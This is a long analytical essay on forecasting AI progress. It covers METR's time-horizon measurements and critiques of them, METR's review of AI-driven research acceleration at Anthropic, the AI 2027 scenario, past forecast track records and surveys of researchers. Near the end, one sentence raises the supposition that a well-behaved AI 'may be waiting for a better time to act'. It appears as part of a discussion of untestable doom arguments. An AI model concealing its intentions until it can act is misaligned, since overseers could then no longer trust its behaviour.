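tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that METR had put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 per cent success and 25 minutes for 80 per cent. A curve through those two points gives GPT-5 about a 26 per cent chance of success on an eight-hour task. It also implies 99 per cent success only on tasks that take a person half a minute, though METR has too few very short tasks to check this.

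A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR pays to do the tasks are new to each one, so they take longer than someone who already knows the code. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

### Turning a trend into a date

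In March 2025 METR reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, gives a latest estimate of 3.6 months. With a doubling time of d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, which is about 3.3 for seven months and about 10 for 3.6 months.

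Suppose that the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, and that AI could replace programmers once it could do a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to double seven times, which would take about four years at the old rate and two at the new one.

Nobody knows whether a working year is the right threshold. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that this would take an 80 per cent horizon of three years, but he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he now estimated, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months. Together with some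 other changes, it moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. The threshold can't be read off the graph, so a good part of any such forecast depends on the forecaster's judgment.

### Statistical criticism of the graph

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their more flexible curve better predicted results on held-out tasks. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

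This casts more doubt on the interpretation of the horizon than on the trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted the models' estimated ability without converting it into human time, their graph was almost identical to METR's.

The criticism matters more for extrapolation. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it was using in May 2026. Difficulty might level off again among longer tasks, and a small improvement in AI would then raise the horizon hugely. Difficulty might instead rise steeply, and the horizon would stall even as models kept improving.

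The human times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated the effect of such errors and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift a forecast by only about four months. A more serious possibility is that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

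A more basic objection is that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts such measures with temperature, where one degree is always the same amount of "how much hotter". Without such a scale, the claim that AI is becoming exponentially more intelligent has no clear meaning, even if the time horizon does grow exponentially. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which calculates time horizons for a set of mathematical puzzles, adds that they summarise results on one benchmark and do not measure a mechanism. So nobody has a theory of why the horizon doubles at the rate it does, or of what would make it stop. But an imperfect scale is still useful to a forecaster if it predicts something important, such as how much research an AI system can do.

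### Work that is hard to check

METR's older tasks all had clear instructions and automatic scoring. For the November update it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

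AI models seem to be getting better at designing tests. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, while a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Two verbal grades are too few to extrapolate from, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures when developers began releasing reasoning models in 2024, but perhaps not on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

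Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts of AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's graph were 33 times as long as the one observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one observed at Google.

A 33-fold error is only about five doublings, so if AI improved as fast at real work as it does on METR's tasks, real work would lag by about 18 months. Part of the gap may also come from METR's use of people who are new to the task. An experienced employee would finish the same work sooner, so it would count as a shorter task. More important, Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the lag will keep growing.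 But four months is a short time to measure a growth rate, especially when employees choose which tasks to hand over.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

A time horizon measures what a model can do, but the argument for an intelligence explosion also requires evidence that AI speeds up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks looking for this evidence at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

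The main public evidence is AECI, an index that combines many test scores into one number. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's best models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year from then on. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's overall conclusion that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3.

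METR thinks a mixture of causes started the acceleration and that AI now accounts for most of it. It put AI's share in October 2026 at "perhaps ≈80%" and called this a guess. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from what METR published, including the reasons for ruling out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Outsiders can therefore check that the index rose faster, but they mostly have to trust METR about why. Even the removed evidence might not settle the cause, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

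One rival explanation is that Anthropic made a single leap when it introduced Mythos, its largest type of model. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but notes that the index keeps rising quickly when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. Some acceleration after Mythos therefore seems likely, though it may be smaller than METR's central estimate.

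A small experiment supports the idea that better models speed up research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had an AI model, so the experiment doesn't measure the whole benefit of AI. The task also had an easily checked result.

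### From faster research to superintelligence

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of progress would be more dramatic than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. The reasoning is as follows:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
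2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the amount of work, so the researchers have to get four to nine times as much done.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary speed-up is perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match for the calculated figure. But the calculation magnifies any error in its starting point. If computing power and algorithms used to contribute equally, and AI caused all the acceleration, the work done has to rise 2.6-fold by the end of the second step at METR's lower limit of 1.3, and 25-fold at its upper limit of 3. Nearly any number the staff gave would have fallen within that range, and people are often poor judges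 of how much faster a tool makes them.

If the speed-up compounds, a "naive extrapolation", in Cotra's words, leads to superintelligence within a year.

Tom Davidson is more cautious in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI must do more research work, that work must add to total research effort even if computing power stays the same, and the extra effort must produce better AI. He now considers the first link much stronger than he did before. On the second, he argues that a twofold speed-up without faster growth in computing power refutes the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but that a shortage could still slow progress later. He has become only slightly more confident about the third. He concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but that whether progress would then keep accelerating "still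 could go either way".

### The AI 2027 scenario

Some forecasters turn such trends into a story. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over its research. The main steps are:

- In March 2027, AI can do the work of the best programmers, faster and in many copies. AI research now goes about five times as fast as it would without AI.
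- By late summer, AI matches the best human researchers at every part of AI research, which goes about 25 times as fast.
- In November, AI is far better than any human researcher, and research goes about 250 times as fast.
- By the end of the year, AI is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

The forecasters estimated how long each step would take people working without AI, then divided by the speed-up from AI. For example, a step that would take people 20 years takes about ten weeks if AI makes research 100 times as fast. The speed-ups make the later steps short even if the estimates of human time are several times too low. But nobody has built a system far better than all human researchers, so any estimate of how long it would take people can only be a guess.

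Critics have focused on the early part of the scenario, which can be compared with data. One of its time-horizon curves grew faster than exponentially, like the example of shrinking doubling times given with Good's argument. A reader who replied to tdo in 2025 pointed out that this curve reached four hours at 80 per cent success by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. Naam found a larger gap in 2026, when the scenario implied horizons more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work.

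In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. They considered most of their qualitative predictions on schedule. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, before any adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff.

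In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". They did not know what horizon would be enough to automate coding, or even whether any finite horizon would be. They also said that people disagree strongly about whether horizons are growing faster than exponentially, and that the answer can change the forecast enormously. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, which is closer to what they want to predict but harder for outsiders to measure.

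METR's report on Anthropic then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to move their dates much earlier. On 10 November, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if it could then employ the best human researchers in the world. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

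They calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which puts this acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. This is compatible with their earlier finding that progress was slower than predicted, because that finding covered a broad set of measurements, while the new figure covers only the speed-up from AI at one company. Their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November 2026. They say the model was wrong and that they don't yet know why.

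Several simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the forecasters' old model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Many of these methods use information from Anthropic, so an error in that information would shift several of the dates together, which makes their agreement less convincing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He warns against treating superintelligence in that year as the expected outcome, because small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a long way.

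### The inferences between longer tasks and godlike powers

Someone who starts from METR's graph needs all of the following to reach godlike powers by this route.

| Inference | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will complete much longer software tasks that computers can check | Strong past trend, but few reliable measurements beyond 16 hours |
| The skill will carry over to work that requires judgment | Mixed: models are weaker at such work but have improved |
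| AI with these skills will speed up AI research | Fairly good, though Anthropic has withheld much of it |
| AI will be able to do all of that research | Indirect: extrapolations only |
| Progress will then keep accelerating | Uncertain estimates that point both ways |
| The resulting systems will far exceed the best humans at nearly every task | Some in mathematics, little in most other fields |
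| Those systems will gain powers that people can neither match nor foresee | None from these trends |

METR (2026) provides evidence on the fourth inference. It tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before the model's release in November and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. This section has no evidence on the seventh inference because time horizons and AECI measure capability, not power.

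A long chain of inferences also makes the conclusion very sensitive to confidence in each one. If each inference has an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the probability that all seven hold is about 21 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is about 70 per cent.

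## The record of past forecasts

Trust in a chain of inferences like this should depend partly on how well people have predicted AI before. Most famous forecasts that machines would soon replace people named dates that were too early. Since 2021, however, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, especially in mathematics.

### Forecasts that were too early

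In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but in 1985 they were still far from it. I. J. Good, in the paper that introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. Of the forecasts whose deadlines have passed, Good's comes closest to predicting godlike AI, and it failed. But Good claimed only better than even odds, and forecasts made at such odds should often fail.

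In the late 1950s, Simon and Allen Newell had made a narrower forecast, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, about thirty years later than they predicted. They were right that a machine would do it, but their date would have badly misled anyone who planned around it.

Geoffrey Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would be better than them at reading medical scans within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 programs could match radiologists at some narrow tasks, but American hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists in large numbers. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order, and take responsibility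 for the result, so better image analysis was not enough to replace them.

Assessments of Ray Kurzweil's record differ widely. In 1999 he published well over a hundred predictions for 2009, including that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. He judged 86 per cent of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged about two-fifths at least weakly true, and they judged his predictions for 2019 more harshly. His forecast of human-level AI around 2029 is still open. So is Vernor Vinge's forecast of a singularity between 2005 and 2030, as reported by Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

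Company leaders have an obvious reason to name early dates, because they are raising money. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in one city in 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true inside Anthropic. It had not come true for programmers in general, and he had not specified whose code he meant.

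These examples are all famous, and people remember forecasts partly because they went wrong. State of AI Report's *Predictions* avoids this problem by grading every prediction that annual review makes. The success rate is 44 per cent for hardware, and 38 per cent for both geopolitics and investment. The errors were usually in timing, not direction. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Some credit for direction is reasonable, but if a forecast may come true at any time, it can never be marked wrong.

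### Test scores that rose faster than expected

In August 2021 a research group led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four tests. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per question. Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

The forecasters did worst on MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best score was 6.9 per cent when they started, and they expected 12.7 per cent by 30 June 2022. The actual score was 50.3 per cent, about what they had predicted for 2025. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU they expected 57.1 per cent, and the result was 68 per cent. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected at recognising actions in videos, but somewhat slower at recognising pictures altered to fool the model.

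The error on MATH looked larger by chance, because the record score came out on the day the forecasts fell due. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Samotsvety worked without that limit and gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3 per cent even by 2026.

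One reader pointed out that hardly anyone had yet tried to do well on MATH, so its low scores were a poor guide to how hard it was. Scores on an older test, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of its publication. This is a good argument for wider forecast ranges on new tests, though the reader admitted making it with hindsight.

Some forecasters learned from the experience. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for the following year. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, he had given a 41 per cent chance to a score at or below the actual one on MATH, and a 66 per cent chance on MMLU, so neither result should have surprised him. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, while the Hypermind forecasters continued to underestimate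 progress in the second year.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 was much larger. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened.

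| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake about the pace of AI than four separate mistakes, because faster progress in language models made all four outcomes more likely. The specialists made the same mistake to a lesser degree. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance of all four, and the specialists' about one in 500.

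Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. So the forecasters were probably not too cautious about all new technology. The errors may have differed because carbon capture needs large plants that take years to pay for and build, while a better language model can raise a test score on the day it comes out.

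Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, but a forecaster still needs a good reason to depart from a trend.

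### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

By 2025 forecasters were less prone to underestimate test scores, at least among those who already expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people predicted what the best scores would be at the end of that year.

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
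| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Some individual forecasters were much too optimistic. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that a model would score 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, by the end of the year, but the best score was 37.2 per cent.

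The 421 people did worse at predicting what would happen outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure. They also thought that 2 per cent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

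Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421, but Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the time horizons that METR measures looked outdated within weeks. The longest time horizon was then about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) replaced the forecast with a guess of over 100 hours.

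The February estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on results for individual tasks: Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the set's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The later trend also suggests that 24 hours was too low. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 80 hours ten months later, though METR's measurements are unreliable at that length.

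In August Cotra scored ten other predictions for 2026 in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). For each of five subjects, Cotra had given an easier task an 80 per cent chance of being achieved by the end of the year and a harder task a 20 per cent chance.

| Subject | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player's results at Slay the Spire 2 after 50 hours: not done |
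| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Film | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not done |
| Making games | Make a simple visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent long text game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: unclear |

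If Cotra's probabilities were accurate, AI should reach about five of the ten milestones by the end of December. By 13 August it had certainly reached two and probably a third. Whether it had reached the paper milestone depends on the definition, because it had proved results good enough for a top journal but might not have been able to write them up alone. This is a respectable record. Cotra thinks milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than predicted, but that most of the lead was in mathematics. Organising events was roughly on schedule. Cotra also warns that these tasks were partly chosen because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

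### A scenario that came mostly true

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a fictional history of the next five years of AI. *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) grades the part that covers 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Predictions | Fully correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
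| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

A grader judged more than half of Kokotajlo's forecasts fully correct, although the share fell from 78 per cent for 2022 to 44 per cent for 2024. His estimate of the computing power behind the largest training run was among the best. His worst errors included a forecast that the chip shortage would ease in 2024. The grader spent only about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition. One reader disputed one of the harshest marks, arguing that Kokotajlo was right that hype would begin to fade in 2024.

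In an interview with the editor Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo took credit for predicting that AI assistants would arrive in 2026. His forecast that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by then was too low. He conceded that he had basically been wrong to expect a flood of AI propaganda, with liberals and conservatives eventually using separate versions of the internet. He also expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Developers did create agents, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead.

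Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists several things he got wrong. For example, he predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in late 2022. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

Luck could explain some of this success. If fifty people had written scenarios in 2021, each with a 5 per cent chance of doing this well by luck, there would have been a 92 per cent chance of at least one such success. But few people were writing detailed scenarios at the time, and Kokotajlo's most accurate predictions were often specific technical ones, so skill probably played a large part. Kokotajlo says he reasoned about the obvious next step for the technology at each stage, and thinks he was lucky to get so many of the years right.

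Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" tended to underestimate what AI could do, but the same method then led him to overestimate progress in 2025 in *AI 2027*. That scenario predicted that AI would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the best score was 74.5 per cent. *AI 2027* slightly underestimated OpenAI's annual revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

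### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers shows how much a forecast can depend on the question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey one year before. They asked another group when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers did not reach a 50 per cent chance until 2116.

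An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. The date forecast for all jobs should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but it was 69 years later. Both questions concerned what machines could do, so the time employers would need to adopt them does not explain the gap. Differences between the two groups of respondents cannot easily explain it either, because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random.

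The most likely cause is that the questions made researchers think of different things. "Every task" suggests a single very capable machine. Before answering about all occupations, researchers had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, and name one that might be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest case first probably led them to give a later date for all occupations. Researchers also tended to give earlier dates when asked for the year by which something would be 50 per cent likely than when asked how likely it was by a given year.

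The answer also depends on who is asked. The 421 people in the 2025 survey were asked about almost the same milestone as Grace's first group, and half of them expected it by 2030, compared with 2047 for that group. Most had heard about the survey through a newsletter and social media posts from a group concerned with AI, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10 per cent. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less. Those who expected the milestone by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later.

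### Disagreement in late 2026

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, shortened his timeline for superintelligence. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030.

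Patel's reasons included METR's findings at Anthropic and the rapid growth in the share of Anthropic's research work led by Claude, which had been under 1 per cent as recently as February. But his main argument concerns mathematics, where an OpenAI model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Sceptics reply that AI solves problems other people have posed and does not invent new theories. Patel accepts this, but thinks it matters less in AI research, because an AI company mainly wants methods that work, even if nobody can explain them, whereas mathematicians want to understand. A system that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be worth more to the company than to mathematicians.

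This is a good reason to expect AI to speed up AI research, but it is weaker support for his date, because full-scale tests of new training methods take much longer than checking proofs. His conclusion about "every field" also requires the resulting systems to become good at work that is hard to check.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a conversation with Kokotajlo on 27 November, published in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. The table compares his forecasts with others.

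| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| Survey of 421 people, 2025 | Almost the same | Half expected it by 2030 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least equals the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
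| Erdil, November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving AI software for a long time without more computing power or new outside data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify confidence that they could. They agreed that the gap between 20 and 50 per cent is not enormous, and that even the lower figure should worry governments. Erdil also made checkable predictions for 2027, including that AI would be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

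Individual forecasts have also changed substantially within months. In February 2026, Eli Lifland's median forecast for the full automation of coding was in the early 2030s. By November, he and his colleagues all expected AI to surpass the best human AI researchers, a harder milestone, during 2027. It is sensible to revise a forecast on new evidence, but one that can move by several years in nine months is only a rough guide for planning.

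One wrong assumption can cause a large error in a forecast. In 2020 Cotra estimated when people could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy, with a median of about 2050. A later review by Scott Alexander, quoted by a reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo, found that Cotra had been close on companies' spending and the price of computing. But the review also found that algorithms had become 200 per cent more efficient each year, while Cotra had expected 30 per cent. Over five years, the assumed rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the actual rate by 243.

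### What the record supports

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that AI capabilities often arrive faster than experts expect. This fairly describes progress on mathematics tests since 2021 and AI's contribution to research at Anthropic in 2026. But not every forecast is too cautious. The forecasts for 2025 contained errors in both directions, and people who had just been surprised by fast progress could easily overcorrect.

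The recent underestimates by Steinhardt's forecasters concerned scores on fixed tests, whereas the famous overestimates by Simon and Hinton concerned machines taking over entire jobs. A forecaster could therefore expect too little progress on tests and still expect machines to take over jobs too early. Superintelligence would require success at both the tests and the jobs.

In the 2022 tournament, the people who predicted AI best in the short run disagreed about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk by 2100. With so few questions, the institute could have missed a weak relationship, but nobody can yet use those scores to choose between optimists and pessimists.

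Nobody has yet scored a modern forecast of godlike powers, because the deadlines are still ahead. The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the specialists 9 per cent. Even if he does, forecasts of AI far more capable than people will remain untested, because the question only covers AI that matches people.

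## Why these forecasts are hard to judge in advance

Some forecasts of godlike AI will be hard to score even after their deadlines pass, because the forecasters never said what would have to happen for them to be right. Others predict things that skeptics also predict. Forecasters could correct several of these faults, none of which makes a forecast false.

### What would count as godlike

No test result or event would show that an AI system had become "godlike", and the term "superintelligence" has much the same problem. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research believes that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Weyl means a collective, self-regulating system rather than a single machine, and under that definition a forecast of superintelligence by 2030 has already come true.

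Forecasters usually replace vague words with something measurable, but this can change what they are forecasting. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives an example from the forecasting site Metaculus, where more than 1,300 people put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 per cent. The question defined parity by results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96 per cent on that definition, but thought it meant little for policy because exam results did not even show whether AI could replace workers.

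AI's uneven progress across fields also makes these forecasts hard to judge. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by the research organisation RAND, a system better than people in 80 per cent of fields could be very close to general intelligence or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20 per cent. If the missing fields were, say, running a laboratory and negotiating with governments, the system might have little power despite its strengths elsewhere.

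A vague forecast can still be wrong. "A severe storm is coming" sets no minimum wind speed, but a week of calm weather would refute it. If AI in 2040 could do no more than AI in 2026, the people who now expect godlike powers within years would have been wrong. Vagueness matters most when the result falls between no progress and clearly godlike powers, which is also the most likely outcome.

### Whether anything could count against the claim

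If godlike powers are by definition ones that nobody can foresee, a believer can explain away almost any evidence against the forecast. The believer can say that an AI that fails at a task will gain its powers later, or that one that behaves well may be waiting for a better time to act.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as untestable in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay published through their AI company, Mechanize. They argue that a theory about how training shapes AI systems ought to predict something about the systems we already have. If it makes predictions only about future superintelligence, nobody can test it in time. They do not ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof, which would be unreasonable.

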